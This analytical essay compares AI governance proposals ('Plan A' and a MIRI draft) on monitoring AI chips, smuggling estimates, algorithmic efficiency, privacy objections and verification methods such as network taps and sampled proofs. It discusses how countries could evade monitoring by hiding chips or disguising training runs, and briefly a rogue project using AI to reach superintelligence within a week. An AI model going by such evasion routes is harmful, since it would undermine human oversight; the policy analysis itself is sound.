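Plan A and the MIRI draft differ most clearly on research. In the discussion of AI Futures Project's announcement, one reader warns that scientists could discover and publish a method so efficient that dangerous AI would run on modest hardware, whatever happened to the big data centres. Another replies that Plan A includes significant attempts to slow such progress. A third points out that if American and Chinese officials both knew about an extremely efficient method and kept it from the public, each government could use it in a covert project without the other finding out. Publication makes it harder for one country to get ahead secretly, but it also helps unmonitored small groups. For someone worried mainly about individuals, this is a strong argument for the MIRI approach, if its research ban could work.

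### Rules that already exist

Current controls apply mainly to the manufacture and sale of chips. In October 2022 the United States restricted sales of high-performance chips to China, and later rules on chips and chipmaking equipment affected dozens of countries. In January 2026 the US Commerce Department began to consider sales of some advanced chips to China case by case, with conditions on the seller and the buyer. Licensing sales this way lets officials ask who will receive a chip, but it doesn't give them a log of what the chip computes afterwards.

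Some rules apply to the size of a training run instead. A 2023 US executive order required developers to report runs above 10²⁶ operations, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The EU's AI Act requires developers to notify the European Commission about general-purpose models that took more than 10²⁵ operations to train. The Commission relies on developers to count their own operations and has no inspectors who check the chips.

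The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, wants Congress to close gaps in the chip controls, and wants intelligence agencies to develop ways to monitor other countries' AI computing without their cooperation. It also recommends government research programmes on verification, and building one fully verifiable data centre where engineers could test whether the verification methods work against people trying to cheat.

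## How long would watching only AI chips be enough?

Chip-level monitoring protects people as long as a dangerous model needs more computing power than anyone can assemble unnoticed. Unmonitored computing power grows when chips go missing and when ordinary hardware improves. Better algorithms matter most, because they reduce the computing power a dangerous model needs. If algorithms keep improving threefold a year, a regime that monitored only AI chips could become unreliable within four to eight years. Halving the pace of research would roughly double that time.

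### Chips that have already gone missing

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that by the end of 2025 smugglers had moved AI chips with the computing power of 290,000 to 1.6 million Nvidia H100s into China, in violation of American export controls. The median estimate, equivalent to 660,000 H100s, is about 3 per cent of the world's AI computing power and a third of China's. If all these chips worked together at 40 per cent utilisation, they would reach the MIRI draft's limit of 10²⁴ operations in about an hour.

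Epoch AI estimated total smuggling in two ways. The first starts from indictments and news reports, which allege the diversion of nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. It discounts doubtful allegations and adds an allowance for undetected smuggling, which gives a median of 530,000. The second multiplies the number of vendors in China by their likely sales and gives 700,000. The range is wide mainly because nobody knows what share of smuggling is detected. Epoch AI's central assumption is that a quarter is, partly by analogy with tax evasion, but it allows for anything from 10 to 80 per cent.

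Two alleged cases make up almost 90 per cent of the documented total. This is mildly encouraging for inspectors because large diversions leave large gaps in an inventory. In one, a cloud company had reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia counted about 86,000 at the company's sites. Courts haven't yet tested most of these allegations.

Under a future agreement with the United States, China could declare many of the smuggled chips, since reselling them is legal there and many may sit in ordinary data centres. But if China wanted to cheat, sales records would lead inspectors to the wrong buyers. Plan A assumes that each country could hide at most 1.5 per cent of its chips. If the 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents were a third of China's stock, the total was about 2 million, and 1.5 per cent of that would be 30,000. To leave only that many hidden, China would have to declare,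 or inspectors would have to find, about 95 per cent of the smuggled chips.

According to Astral Codex Ten, the AI Futures Project calculates that a secret military project using the hidden 1.5 per cent would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. A sudden breakthrough in efficiency could shorten that time. A defender of the plan replies in *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* that breakthroughs that work with far less computing power than the frontier uses seem rare.

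### Gaming cards and scattered sites

*Are Consumer GPUs a Problem for US Export Controls?*, a paper from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy that predates GPT-5, examines whether China could substitute gaming cards for restricted AI chips. It estimates that data-centre chips would train large models about three times as fast as gaming cards in 2025 and five times as fast by 2035. But high-end gaming cards cost less than a tenth as much. On those figures, a dollar spent on gaming cards would still have bought over three times as much training in 2025, before counting the cost of electricity, networking and extensive engineering.

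IAPS thinks a well-funded Chinese effort could collect hundreds of thousands of these cards, or even millions, over ten years. They would probably provide no more than a fifth as much computing power as China gets from its own AI chips. That would be enough to replicate GPT-4 quickly and, within five years, to match the computing power IAPS expected GPT-5 to use. Better enforcement could cut the number of cards to about a third of that.

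The MIRI draft sets such low limits that much smaller collections of chips matter. If a gaming card does a third of an H100's work, 240 gaming cards could perform 10²⁴ operations in a year. The draft would forbid such a collection, but a register of AI chips wouldn't show where it was.

Spreading a training run over many sites has so far been a smaller problem. Astral Codex Ten puts the largest successful decentralised run at about 0.1 per cent of frontier scale, and even that used AI chips. This is reassuring about the frontier, but less so about any particular capability, because better algorithms reduce the computing power needed to reach it. If algorithms improve threefold a year, the computing power needed for today's frontier capability falls a thousandfold in a little over six years. A decentralised run no larger than today's largest could then reproduce that capability.

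### Five to ten per cent of the world's devices

According to Astral Codex Ten, Plan A estimates that training one frontier model would take about 5 to 10 per cent of all the phones and computers in the world today. If there are 5 billion devices, as assumed earlier, that is 250 to 500 million. Even the Chinese government couldn't secretly use that many, so Plan A leaves existing phones and laptops alone.

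The plan does include measures for a boom in consumer hardware. If production seemed likely to roughly double from its current level, governments could cap it and let manufacturers trade permits, which would work like a tax. They could also have manufacturers redesign consumer chips so that the chips can't train AI, and exempt those chips from the cap. At current growth rates, production would double by the mid-2030s, but explosive economic growth driven by AI could make that happen sooner.

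The estimate depends on the size and length of the training run, the speed of the devices and the capacity lost by linking them over slow connections. Suppose a frontier run takes 10²⁷ operations and has to finish in three months. The desktop from the earlier examples could do 7.5 × 10²⁰ operations in that time. The run would need 1.3 million such desktops (0.03 per cent of 5 billion devices) if linking them wasted no capacity, and 130 million (2.7 per cent) if it wasted 99 per cent. An average sample of devices would have to be larger, because it would include many phones much slower than the desktop.

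If the estimate is about matching the most advanced AI at any given time, it should become more likely to hold each year. AI companies' computing power is growing faster than that of consumer devices, so matching it would take a larger share of the world's devices every year.

The number of devices needed for a given dangerous capability falls as algorithms improve. Suppose a model that would need 250 to 500 million devices today is already dangerous, and algorithms improve threefold a year. Even if devices got no faster, the same capability would need 1 to 2 million devices after five years and about 4,000 to 8,500 after ten, which is as many as a university or a medium-sized company has.

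Plan A's trigger for taxing or redesigning consumer chips therefore responds to the slower of the two trends. If algorithms improve threefold each year, the effect is the same as hardware doubling every seven or eight months, or about a dozen times before the mid-2030s. The trigger makes sense only if the plan also slows algorithmic progress. Plan A tries to do this partly by making companies publish their discoveries, which reduces the reward for finding them. A commenter on AI Futures Project's announcement reports that a team member conceded on a podcast that most of the slowdown would have to come from regulation.

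### How quickly the requirement shrinks

*What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, one of MIRI's answers to readers of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that governments can find every relevant data centre as long as training a leading model takes more than 100,000 chips. Even 10,000 chips running on diesel generators would need about one tanker of fuel a day.

The table below shows how long it would be before a dangerous capability that takes 100,000 H100s to train today could be trained on fewer in the same time. The first two columns of years assume that training efficiency improves tenfold and threefold a year. The last assumes that it improves threefold every two years.

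| H100s needed | Scher and colleagues' view of finding them | Tenfold gain | Threefold gain | Half the threefold pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | unclear | 2 years | 4 years | 8 years |
| 100 | quite difficult below this size | 3 years | 6 years | 13 years |
| 16 | no need, since the draft allows them | 4 years | 8 years | 16 years |
| One-third (one gaming card) | not discussed | 5 years | 11 years | 23 years |

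Faster hardware would shorten the time until a single card is enough. That time would be longer if no model is dangerous yet. At a threefold yearly gain, the regime would have about two more years if a dangerous capability needs ten times as much computing power as today's frontier. The later rows are less certain than the first, because Gundlach and colleagues found that many algorithmic gains mainly help large training runs.

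None of this applies to models that companies have already published. Plan A's ban on new open-weight models would begin after 2030, and nobody would search people's computers for the old ones. In mid-2026, Astral Codex Ten expected open models to match Anthropic's Fable and Mythos within 6 to 12 months if trends held, so the open models already available when a regime began in 2030 would be considerably more capable than those.

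One reader of the AI Futures Project announcement objects that if companies must publish their research, somebody could use the new techniques to make an existing open-weight model dangerous. Such an upgrade could take much less computing power than training from scratch, so the table may overstate how long watching only AI chips would be enough.

### Why monitoring might have to widen

On one argument, monitoring AI chips is the first stage of monitoring every device. Suppose an authority monitors every collection of chips large enough to train a dangerous model. A few years later, better algorithms let a smaller collection do the same, so the authority has to lower its threshold. If this continues, the threshold eventually reaches home computers. The authority must then either monitor those too or accept that it can no longer prevent people from training dangerous models.

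People who support chip controls accept much of this. *If Anyone Builds It* warns that smaller and smaller numbers of chips will become dangerous if research continues. Astral Codex Ten writes that once academic-grade hardware is enough, no agreement can work without trust, because anyone could be hiding a few scattered supercomputers. It adds that stopping the trend entirely could require "authoritarian-seeming interventions or a generalized slowdown of economic progress".

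The argument assumes that efficiency will keep improving until a home computer is enough for dangerous AI. Any capability must require some minimum amount of computation, but nobody knows whether a home computer could supply it. The argument also assumes that governments will respond only by monitoring more machines, although they could try to stop the amount of computation required from falling or the hardware from improving.

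Lowering the threshold is the simplest response, but the regime could then quickly reach ordinary people. If algorithms improved threefold a year, the coalition would have to divide the MIRI draft's allowance of 16 unmonitored H100s by three every year to keep the five-year margin behind it. The allowance would fall below one H100 after two and a half years and reach a single gaming card after three and a half. Accepting a margin of one year instead of five would gain the coalition only about 18 months.

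### Changing the hardware

Halting progress in chips would help surprisingly little by itself. It delayed the desktop in the earlier calculation by only about two years.

A reader in the AI Futures Project discussion proposes the more radical step of destroying many existing AI chips, along with the factories and machines that make them. The reader thinks rebuilding the industry and training leading models again would take 10 to 20 years, even if the agreement collapsed. MIRI similarly expects that a technologically advanced country would need over a decade to replicate the supply chain.

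Daniel Kokotajlo replies that this might be as good as Plan A or better, but he worries that 100,000 hidden chips would be worth much more to a secret project if nobody else had any. The reader answers that most AI chips break after about five years of use, so the secret project would need new ones. The two also disagree about how disruptive this would be. The reader expects little effect outside the AI industry, while Kokotajlo imagines a world in which people have "learned to live without computers". *If Anyone Builds It* suggests that factories could keep making phone chips under supervision, but that would leave consumer hardware as a gap.

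Redesigning consumer chips is meant to address that gap. Nvidia has already limited the AI performance of some gaming cards, as IAPS notes, so a partial version is possible. A general rule is harder to write, and IAPS knows of no technical definition precise enough to stop chip designers from working around it. Even a chip that can't train a model might still be able to run one.

Older devices would also remain in use for years. If people replaced a fifth of their devices every year at random, about a third of today's 5 billion would still be in use after five years, and more than 500 million after ten. In the example above, a capability that needs 5 per cent of the world's devices now would need only about 4,000 devices after ten years. A redesign would therefore have to begin long before the danger was obvious, or be combined with a slowdown in algorithmic progress.

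### Watching researchers instead

Slowing research on algorithms would do more than any of the hardware measures. *If Anyone Builds It* predicts that a ban on publishing certain research, like the one in the MIRI draft, would deter almost everyone, since most people don't want to break the law. It also expresses hope for a taboo among scientists like the one that followed the 1975 Asilomar conference, where biologists agreed not to do certain experiments with recombinant DNA.

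A participant in the AI Futures Project discussion would go further and let only researchers with security clearances learn about advanced methods. Passing them on would be a serious crime. Investigators would check that applicants led stable lives, weren't political extremists and couldn't easily be blackmailed. The United States and China would each station officials permanently in the other's laboratories.

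This would move some of the surveillance from machines to people. At first, it would affect far fewer people. Leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical researchers, compared with the 5 billion devices in the earlier example, and those researchers could choose another career. But the authority would be examining their work, their contacts and possibly their private lives, which is more intrusive than counting chips.

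How far surveillance would spread depends on what the law prohibits. An authority can enforce a ban on publishing by reading what people publish, but to enforce a ban on private research, it would need to know what people discuss with colleagues and try out at home. Inspectors can catch large experiments by watching data centres, but to catch small ones they would have to watch the researchers. As useful experiments became possible on cheaper hardware, enforcing a complete ban on research would require watching more people, including some of the tens of millions of software engineers. A complete ban on dangerous computing would have the same problem.

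AI that does research would make this problem worse. *If Anyone Builds It* warns that such systems would be easy to copy and might run on modest hardware. Even an authority that had identified every human expert would then have to go back to searching for computers, this time for those running these systems.

Kokotajlo objects that restricting what researchers may say would also make it harder for the public to judge the risks of AI and the developers' claims about safety. Another participant in the AI Futures Project discussion doubts that officials could enforce such restrictions well. He imagines a regulator with 200 employees trying to work out whether an Indian company's new training data has made its model more dangerous, while other companies copy the method. He thinks governments could slow research by at most about half this way, which corresponds to the last column of the table.

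Governments might get a similar slowdown without watching researchers. Testing new algorithms takes computing power, so a shortage of chips would slow research too. A member of Lightcone, which helped produce the scenario, guesses that heavy restrictions on chip supply could gain 15 to 30 years. The guess is untested, but it is an argument for limiting the number of chips as well as monitoring them.

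### A regime with an end date

MIRI doesn't think the regime could be permanent. In *Can a monitoring regime last forever?*, from If Anyone Builds It, MIRI argues that researchers would probably find much more efficient methods eventually, or somebody would get around the ban. Humanity could in theory stay at its present level of competence forever, but MIRI guesses that this would require "draconian control of people's thoughts and activities". MIRI would consider permanent stagnation a poor choice even without such control.

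MIRI's best idea for using the time is to make human researchers much more intelligent through biotechnology, so that they could build superintelligence safely on the first attempt. If this meant altering embryos, the children would need at least two decades to grow up. At a threefold yearly gain, monitoring only AI chips wouldn't be enough for that long, so MIRI's plan depends on its research ban working. Kokotajlo is less hopeful than MIRI about the result, because more intelligent people might build superintelligence sooner.

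Plan A aims to finish within a decade or two, with AI systems doing much of the safety research during the planned pause. The hurry is partly political. Astral Codex Ten points out that the nuclear arms treaties START and New START together lasted a few decades, while the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran barely survived two years.

A temporary regime can also leave the world in a more dangerous position when it ends. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* describes how Plan A lets computing power accumulate, along with published algorithms that companies aren't allowed to use. Someone who broke the agreement could adopt all of these algorithms almost at once. The essay warns that a single secret project might then use AI to improve AI at an accelerating rate and reach superintelligence within a week. During the 2030s, more and more companies and countries would gain the means to do this.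 Destroying the chips would leave such a project with much less computing power, but it would also deprive Plan A of the automated researchers that are supposed to solve the safety problem.

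## Does monitoring only AI chips escape the police-state objection?

When the AI Futures Project published Plan A in July 2026, several critics called its rules on AI chips an "Orwellian dystopia" or a "global panopticon". Whether they are right depends on what the inspectors would check. Inspectors can count chips without learning anything about ordinary people, but if they also read what people ask AI models, that could be as intrusive as searching everyone's computers.

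### Rules for factories

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten and worked on the plan, replied that its rules would fall on companies. Chip factories, their customers and data centres would register with the government and accept inspections, and anyone who wanted to resell a chip would need permission. He compares this with how the United States regulates potentially addictive medicines such as Xanax and Adderall. Manufacturers and pharmacies have to register, pass inspections and guard against theft, and pharmacies record each sale in a database that every doctor in the state can read. Patients put up with paperwork and occasional shortages, but a month's supply of Xanax costs only $14, and Alexander doesn't think the rules have made the country a dystopia.

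He expects Plan A to make the chip industry one of the most heavily regulated in America, moving it from about the 50th percentile of regulation to the 95th. These numbers are rough. His own estimate was a move from the 40th to the 75th, while a chip expert he consulted said from the 20th to the 95th. He guesses chips might cost a few per cent more. The price of a given amount of computing falls by about 30 per cent a year, so seven weeks of ordinary progress would offset a 5 per cent increase.

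Alexander also counts a possible tax on consumer hardware and the end of new open-weight models as drawbacks. He says that losing open models would be a real loss of freedom but not surveillance, because companies would just stop releasing them. He suspects that few would have been released anyway. The latest open models cost over $100 million to train, and a company that had spent $10 billion on a model in 2030 might not want to give it away.

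He adds that the Trump administration introduced similar rules in January 2026, when it allowed sales of certain chips to China. Chipmakers have to verify who their customers are, make sure those customers check their own customers, certify that the chips are physically secure, and have an outside laboratory confirm how powerful the chips are. As far as he knows, the people who consider Plan A a threat to freedom said nothing about these rules.

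The comparison with medicines works well for chip factories but less well for data centres. Someone who inspects a Xanax factory learns nothing about the people who take Xanax. Data centres handle what their customers write, so a person with full access to one could learn a great deal about those customers.

### What passes through a data centre

*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critical review that appears to be by the pseudonymous blogger 1a3orn, makes this the centre of its privacy objection. Plan A would put nearly all AI chips in places where governments could tap the optical cables and read the traffic as plain text. The plan's authors also expect almost the whole economy to depend on AI. People would use it to run businesses, design products and plan election campaigns, so access to the data centres would give governments access to nearly everything. Without new open-weight models,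 people couldn't keep their work private by running an up-to-date model themselves. The reviewer asks readers whether they would accept a government with physical access to every file on their computers.

Plan A's protection against this is zero data retention, meaning that AI providers do not store users' prompts or the answers. According to the review, however, the plan would limit how much computing power worldwide could run under zero data retention.

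| Type of AI service | Worldwide limit in H100-equivalents | Share of the total if every limit were reached |
|---|---|---|
| Zero data retention, for consumers | 100,000 | 0.0001% |
| "Probabilistic" zero data retention | 100 million | 0.1% |
| No zero data retention | 100 billion | 99.9% |

"Probabilistic" presumably means that providers would keep a random selection of conversations. If they kept 1 per cent, someone who had 300 conversations a year would have about a 95 per cent chance of having at least one stored.

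The shares in the table are for a future with thousands of times as much computing power as today. The earlier estimate of chip smuggling put 660,000 H100-equivalents at about 3 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, which implies a total of about 22 million. The limit for full privacy would have covered about 0.5 per cent of that total, and the probabilistic limit would have covered the rest. So the limits would become much more restrictive as the world built more chips.

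Even 100,000 H100s could serve many people. If each produced 1,000 tokens a second, which is realistic for a modest model serving many users at once, together they would produce 8.6 trillion tokens a day, or about 1,100 for each of 8 billion people. That is enough for everyone to have a private conversation of perhaps 800 words a day, but far too little for AI agents working all day for their owners. The reviewer also says that only comparatively weak models could run with full privacy.

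The reviewer also objects that the plan has elaborate arrangements to stop the United States and China from abandoning the agreement, but nothing comparable to make either of them keep its promise of zero data retention. A government could drop the privacy rules and keep everything else. One reader of the review thinks this problem is general, because any plan that avoids concentrating power has a similar alternative that gives more power to the governments carrying it out, and the reader expects them to choose that alternative.

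### The authors' replies on privacy

In the discussion under the review, one of Plan A's authors replied that surveillance would be worse under every alternative except a complete shutdown of AI development. The author argued that under those alternatives, fewer companies and countries would have the best AI, and the public would know much less about how developers trained it and how governments regulated it. The author accepted that the two governments could switch to a more authoritarian version of Plan A, but thought this objection applied equally to the other plans.

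The author also wrote that Plan A would still work reasonably well without the ban on open-weight models and with a much larger share of AI use under zero data retention. This concession is important because a supporter could drop the parts the reviewer dislikes most. But when another reader said that terrorists would then engineer pandemics, an author agreed that they probably would eventually, and could only hope that society would have built good enough defences by then.

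Another participant doubted that Plan A would change much, because the US government can already, in theory, read people's conversations with closed models and with open models that run on large commercial servers. The only further loss would be models that people run at home, which few people use. The reviewer answered that open weights also let a medium-sized company run a model on servers it controls, and let customers buy from privacy-focused firms such as Tinfoil. These options can protect even people who never use them, as strong encryption does. If hardly anyone except criminals encrypted their messages, encryption would look suspicious.

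The participant agreed that this would be a real loss, but expected companies in several countries to compete on privacy under Plan A, since they would have to share their research and couldn't easily compete by building better models. The reviewer trusted start-ups to offer private services more than they trusted regulators in Europe, China or the United States, but thought governments would probably ban powerful open-weight models with or without Plan A.

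A last comment identified a legal difference. The US government can compel a company to hand over stored conversations if it has good reason to suspect that they contain evidence of a crime. Officials could lie about their reasons, but they would have to lie to somebody outside the government. A company can also challenge a demand in court, and it has nothing to hand over if it didn't store the conversation. An agency with its own tap on the cable could collect conversations without asking the company.

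Alexander answers that people already live with the surveillance they fear. In February 2026 a mass shooter killed eight people in Canada. OpenAI had banned the shooter's ChatGPT account months earlier over posts about gun violence, and about a dozen employees had reportedly debated whether to tell the police before the company's leaders decided against it. Alexander argues that Plan A is the only likely way to end such monitoring, because it calls for zero data retention in consumer AI. But if the review reports the limits correctly, zero retention would help only the users of a small and relatively weak part of the system.

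### Three degrees of intrusion

Alexander and the reviewer can both be right, because they are mostly discussing different tasks.

| Task | What inspectors need | Whose privacy is at stake | What they can find |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting chips | Serial numbers, locations and owners | Companies that own chips | Missing or hidden chips |
| Verifying the size of a training run | Records of the computation, and often the code, data or weights | AI developers | Training above the legal limit |
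| Reading what users ask | Prompts and answers | Everyone who uses AI | Misuse by particular people |

Alexander's comparison with medicines is a good answer to the police-state objection, but only for counting chips. Verifying a training run affects far fewer people than reading people's requests. Developers would worry about their trade secrets, but a developer with thousands of chips can afford lawyers, and people can live private lives without training frontier models.

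These tasks are harder to separate than the table suggests. An operator could claim to be answering customers' questions while secretly training a model, so inspectors who want to rule this out also have to check the answers. They could make secret training harder without seeing any text by limiting the speed of the connections between chips. More thorough methods would record the traffic itself.

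*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* shows how a system for checking training can become a system for checking use. The system's designer wants countries to be able to enforce rules against AI-run influence campaigns, fraud, and help with weapons for people who lack approval. The system would record evidence that identifies every pass through a model, because enforcing these rules takes more than knowing how many operations a data centre performed or how it divided them between training and inference. In principle, inspectors could use this evidence to check almost any rule, and could change the rules without installing new hardware.

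Diplomats would find this flexibility useful, since nobody knows which rules they will need in ten years. But a government could use it to move from checking the size of training runs to screening what people ask, and the public might not see any difference at the data centre. The police-state objection to monitors on personal computers raises the same danger of new uses. Designers could reduce this danger by building equipment that measures only the amount and timing of the traffic, though this would make some violations harder to detect.

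### Power over the supply of computing

The objection goes beyond privacy. Séb Krier, who works on AI policy at Google DeepMind, argues that Plan A would give governments the tools they need for repression, including network taps and the power to shut down 90 per cent of training compute. He thinks the plan's verification system is designed to catch countries that cheat rather than governments that abuse it.

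The AI Futures Project replies in *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* that the US government can already see what happens in data centres if it wants to. The President can take control of a company under the Defense Production Act, a law that lets him direct private industry, or use export controls to stop a company from releasing a model. Alexander mentions that the government temporarily banned Anthropic's Claude Fable over fears of hacking and terrorism. On this view, the taps would spread power, because the public and foreign governments could see what only Washington can see now.

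A reader of the response objected that these existing powers are hard to use, since a President who seized an AI company would use up a great deal of political capital and might lose in court. The response also answers only part of Krier's concern. Publishing the code that trains AI models would help people find out what developers are building and could expose a secret attempt to give a model hidden loyalties, but it wouldn't show whether an intelligence agency was reading people's conversations. One author conceded in the same discussion that Plan A would involve governments in AI more than they are now, and that this is a downside for anyone who expects them to behave badly.

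An older objection is that whoever controls the supply of AI chips will have enormous power, whatever the controls are for. Uranium is a poor comparison here, because a government can make sure that it goes into power stations without watching the people who use the electricity. AI chips are a general-purpose technology, more like electricity than uranium, so rules about their use apply to the people who use them. If a government that was already weakening its country's courts and elections gained control of the chip supply, it might be able to stay in power permanently. Without reading anyone's conversations, it could let its supporters use the best AI and deny it to a newspaper or an opposition party.

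How bad this would be depends on the type of control. Plan A would eventually let either the United States or China stop any chip in a data centre from working. Vitalik Buterin, the co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, distinguishes between a button that stops everyone's AI computing and one that lets a few powerful actors cut off people they dislike while exempting themselves. *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* quotes him as saying that Plan A is closer to the universal button, which he considers a big improvement. A dictator would have less use for that button, because pressing it would also cripple his own country's AI. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) recommends requiring several parties to approve any use of monitoring equipment that can also enforce the rules.

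Under the plan, competition is meant to limit the power of any one government. The plan predicts that, if it goes ahead, by 2035 about ten companies in three to six countries would each have at least a quarter as much computing power as the leader. Alexander is less confident. He points out that a less idealistic government could ban open-weight models, ignore the requirement to publish research, and tell foreign companies to block its citizens. He says that foreign companies always obey when the United States does this.

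It is also unclear who would decide which uses to forbid. The review quotes a passage from the scenario in which the American and Chinese presidents bargain, threaten and yell at each other over a new training method before agreeing to ban it. The scenario's general rule is that countries ban what most of them consider unsafe, "weighted by bargaining clout". The reviewer doubts that this process would lead to wise decisions. The author who replied saw no better procedure available and considered this one a significant improvement on the present situation.

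Ramez Naam, another critic, says that Plan A's restrictions violate at least the spirit of the First and Fourth Amendments to the US constitution, which protect free speech and forbid unreasonable searches. He grants that the plan's authors want to prevent authoritarianism, but thinks their proposals are profoundly authoritarian. He would prefer measures such as independent safety audits.

The authors' main answer to all these critics is that doing nothing would concentrate power too. If developers keep racing, one company may end up far ahead of everyone else, and its government may then take it over or work closely with it. This reply is strong for someone who expects superintelligence within a decade or so, but someone who expects AI to develop like other technologies would see a large new government power with little benefit. Buterin isn't sure which expectation is right, and he suggests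 agreeing in advance on warning signs, such as unemployment above 25 per cent, that would make people more open to a slowdown. That would postpone the most severe controls, although governments would need to develop the verification technology before the signs appeared.

### Checking a computation without reading it

Opponents of strict chip controls also claim that no known technique can identify dangerous uses of AI chips while protecting everyone else's privacy. Mathematical proofs, secure hardware and the inspection of random samples might do both, but all three look more promising for verifying training runs than for finding individual misuse.

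An operator could use a zero-knowledge proof to show that an approved model produced a certain answer, without revealing the question, the answer or the model's weights. A proof can't show that nobody is using a hidden data centre. It also can't show that a conversation was harmless unless somebody has turned "harmless" into a precise test. An operator could prove that a particular program classified the conversation as safe, but the program could be wrong.

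These proofs currently take far too much computing power to cover everything, but random checks could still catch large violations. If a proof takes a million times as much computing as the work it covers, a data centre that reserves 0.1 per cent of its capacity for proofs could prove one token in every billion. If the operator disguised a training run on 10 trillion tokens as ordinary answers, inspectors who chose tokens at random would check it about 10,000 times and almost certainly discover the fraud. They would have a two-in-a-million chance of checking any part of a 2,000-token answer to a terrorist.

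Secure hardware is closer to ordinary use. A chip with confidential computing hides the data it is processing from the operator and can sign a statement about which program it is running. Inspectors could learn that the program was approved without seeing any conversations. Baker and colleagues write that some versions are already common and that built-in features could eventually give inspectors the most accurate picture of what a chip does. But they describe unsolved technical problems and severe security risks, and owners might have to replace many existing chips.

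The signed statement can't establish that the chip can be trusted, because someone may have extracted its secret key or the manufacturer may have built in a back door. *A system overview* expresses doubt that countries will trust commercial suppliers to resist foreign governments, let alone their own. An American who fears surveillance by Washington would probably have to rely on a chip from an American company.

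The third approach lets inspectors check a random sample of the data centre's work. In *A system overview*, network taps give inspectors only hashes of the traffic, and the data centre keeps the original. The inspectors later choose some of the hashes at random, and the operator must feed the matching records into sealed on-site computers, which repeat the work. The inspectors learn only the agreed result, perhaps just whether the work complied with the rules. Confidential data never leaves the building, even in encrypted form.

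Like random proofs, sampling would miss most individual offenders. If inspectors examined one conversation in 10,000, someone who planned an attack over 100 conversations would have a 99 per cent chance of escaping inspection. The inspectors could examine every conversation instead, but then software would read everything people wrote.

The design also isn't meant to protect citizens from their own government. As a precaution, it treats a government and all its companies as one party, and tries to keep that party's secrets from foreign inspectors. It may even make citizens less safe, because the operator has to keep the original records, or enough information to recreate them, for as long as inspectors might ask for them. That conflicts with zero data retention, and a court or an intelligence agency could demand the records in the meantime.

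Most of this equipment exists only on paper. *A system overview* aims for a system that engineers could install within weeks or months, ideally for less than 1 per cent of the cost of the hardware it monitors. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) specifies one important part, a gateway that would capture a data centre's traffic for later checking and prevent the operator from hiding messages in outgoing traffic. Cankaya, in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, says engineers still don't know whether they would have to amplify the optical signal after splitting it for the tap, or whether manufacturers could produce enough of the hardware in time. He wants a demonstration to start with a data centre that only runs finished models.

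Friedman reports that Plan A's own assessment describes core work on physical inspections and large-scale monitoring as not started or not on track. He also rejects the claim that verification would be "trustless", because each country would still have to trust the initial chip count, the monitoring devices, the inspectors and the people who settle disputes.

Baker and colleagues conclude that a determined country could probably get around the technical methods until researchers make substantial progress. Governments could start sooner with whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and ordinary intelligence work. None of these would require reading users' conversations. But nobody knows how well they would work, since a cheating government could choose loyal employees and coach them for the interviews.

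None of these methods was designed to find one dangerous user among millions. The best current test of whether anyone can do that privately is OpenAI's Private Safety Processing. *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (OpenAI, August 2026) describes it as a system for approved businesses that build OpenAI's models into their own software. OpenAI already had programs that checked each exchange separately without storing it, and the new system looks for patterns across several exchanges. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) quotes an OpenAI manager's example of someone who asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation, and about remote access or what security tools can detect in another.

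Either the customer keeps the conversations, or OpenAI stores them encrypted and the customer holds the keys. When the software detects a possible risk, OpenAI's staff see only the type of activity and its severity. A customer who wants to appeal can show the staff the text. OpenAI was testing the system with a few customers in August and planned to begin a wider release in September.

This partly answers the claim that no such technique exists, because staff can act on suspicious behaviour without reading what anyone wrote. But software still has to read all of it, and whoever controls the software decides what it looks for. A government could order a company to make it look for political organising too. False alarms also remain a problem. A security researcher who triggers one can either give up some privacy to explain the work or let OpenAI judge it from a label.

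Anthropic came to a different conclusion around the same time. According to Axios, the company plans to keep data from its most capable models for 30 days because it considers this necessary for security. It expects the decision to be unpopular with customers and to put its business at real risk, especially if competitors don't do the same.

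## What can protect people once a capability has spread?

Someone with a hacking model at home still has to break into somebody else's network, and someone with instructions for making a virus still has to obtain DNA and infect people. Governments and companies can make those later steps harder without watching anyone's computer. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) calls this adaptation, which it defines as reducing the expected harm from an AI capability, taking its spread as given.

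The paper's main example is a criminal who uses AI to write convincing emails that trick employees into revealing passwords. A company can make its employees' contact details harder to find, so the criminal can't target as many people (avoidance). It can train staff to recognise such emails and let very few of them open sensitive files (defence). It can also limit the damage from a break-in, for instance by keeping misleading documents on its servers (remedy). For attacks on infrastructure, remedies include backup power for hospitals and drills for restarting the electricity grid. These measures work whether or not anyone knows who is running the model.

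### Giving defenders the model first

A developer can allow time for adaptation by letting defenders use a dangerous model before the public does. Anthropic did this in April 2026, when it gave Claude Mythos Preview to about 50 organisations that maintain important software. It limited access because, according to its *Project Glasswing* (2026), no company had safeguards strong enough to prevent people from misusing such a model. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more organisations in June, and the company planned a general release once it had better safeguards.

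Within about a month, the first partners and Anthropic had found more than 10,000 flaws that they rated as serious. The internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems, 400 of them serious. While testing the model, Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found with Claude Opus 4.6 two versions earlier.

Flaws took much longer to fix in open-source software, which anyone can use and volunteers often maintain. Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects itself. By 22 May it had reported about 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had fixed 75 of them. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they couldn't keep up. Companies using Claude Opus 4.7, a weaker public model, fixed over 2,100 flaws in their own code in three weeks.

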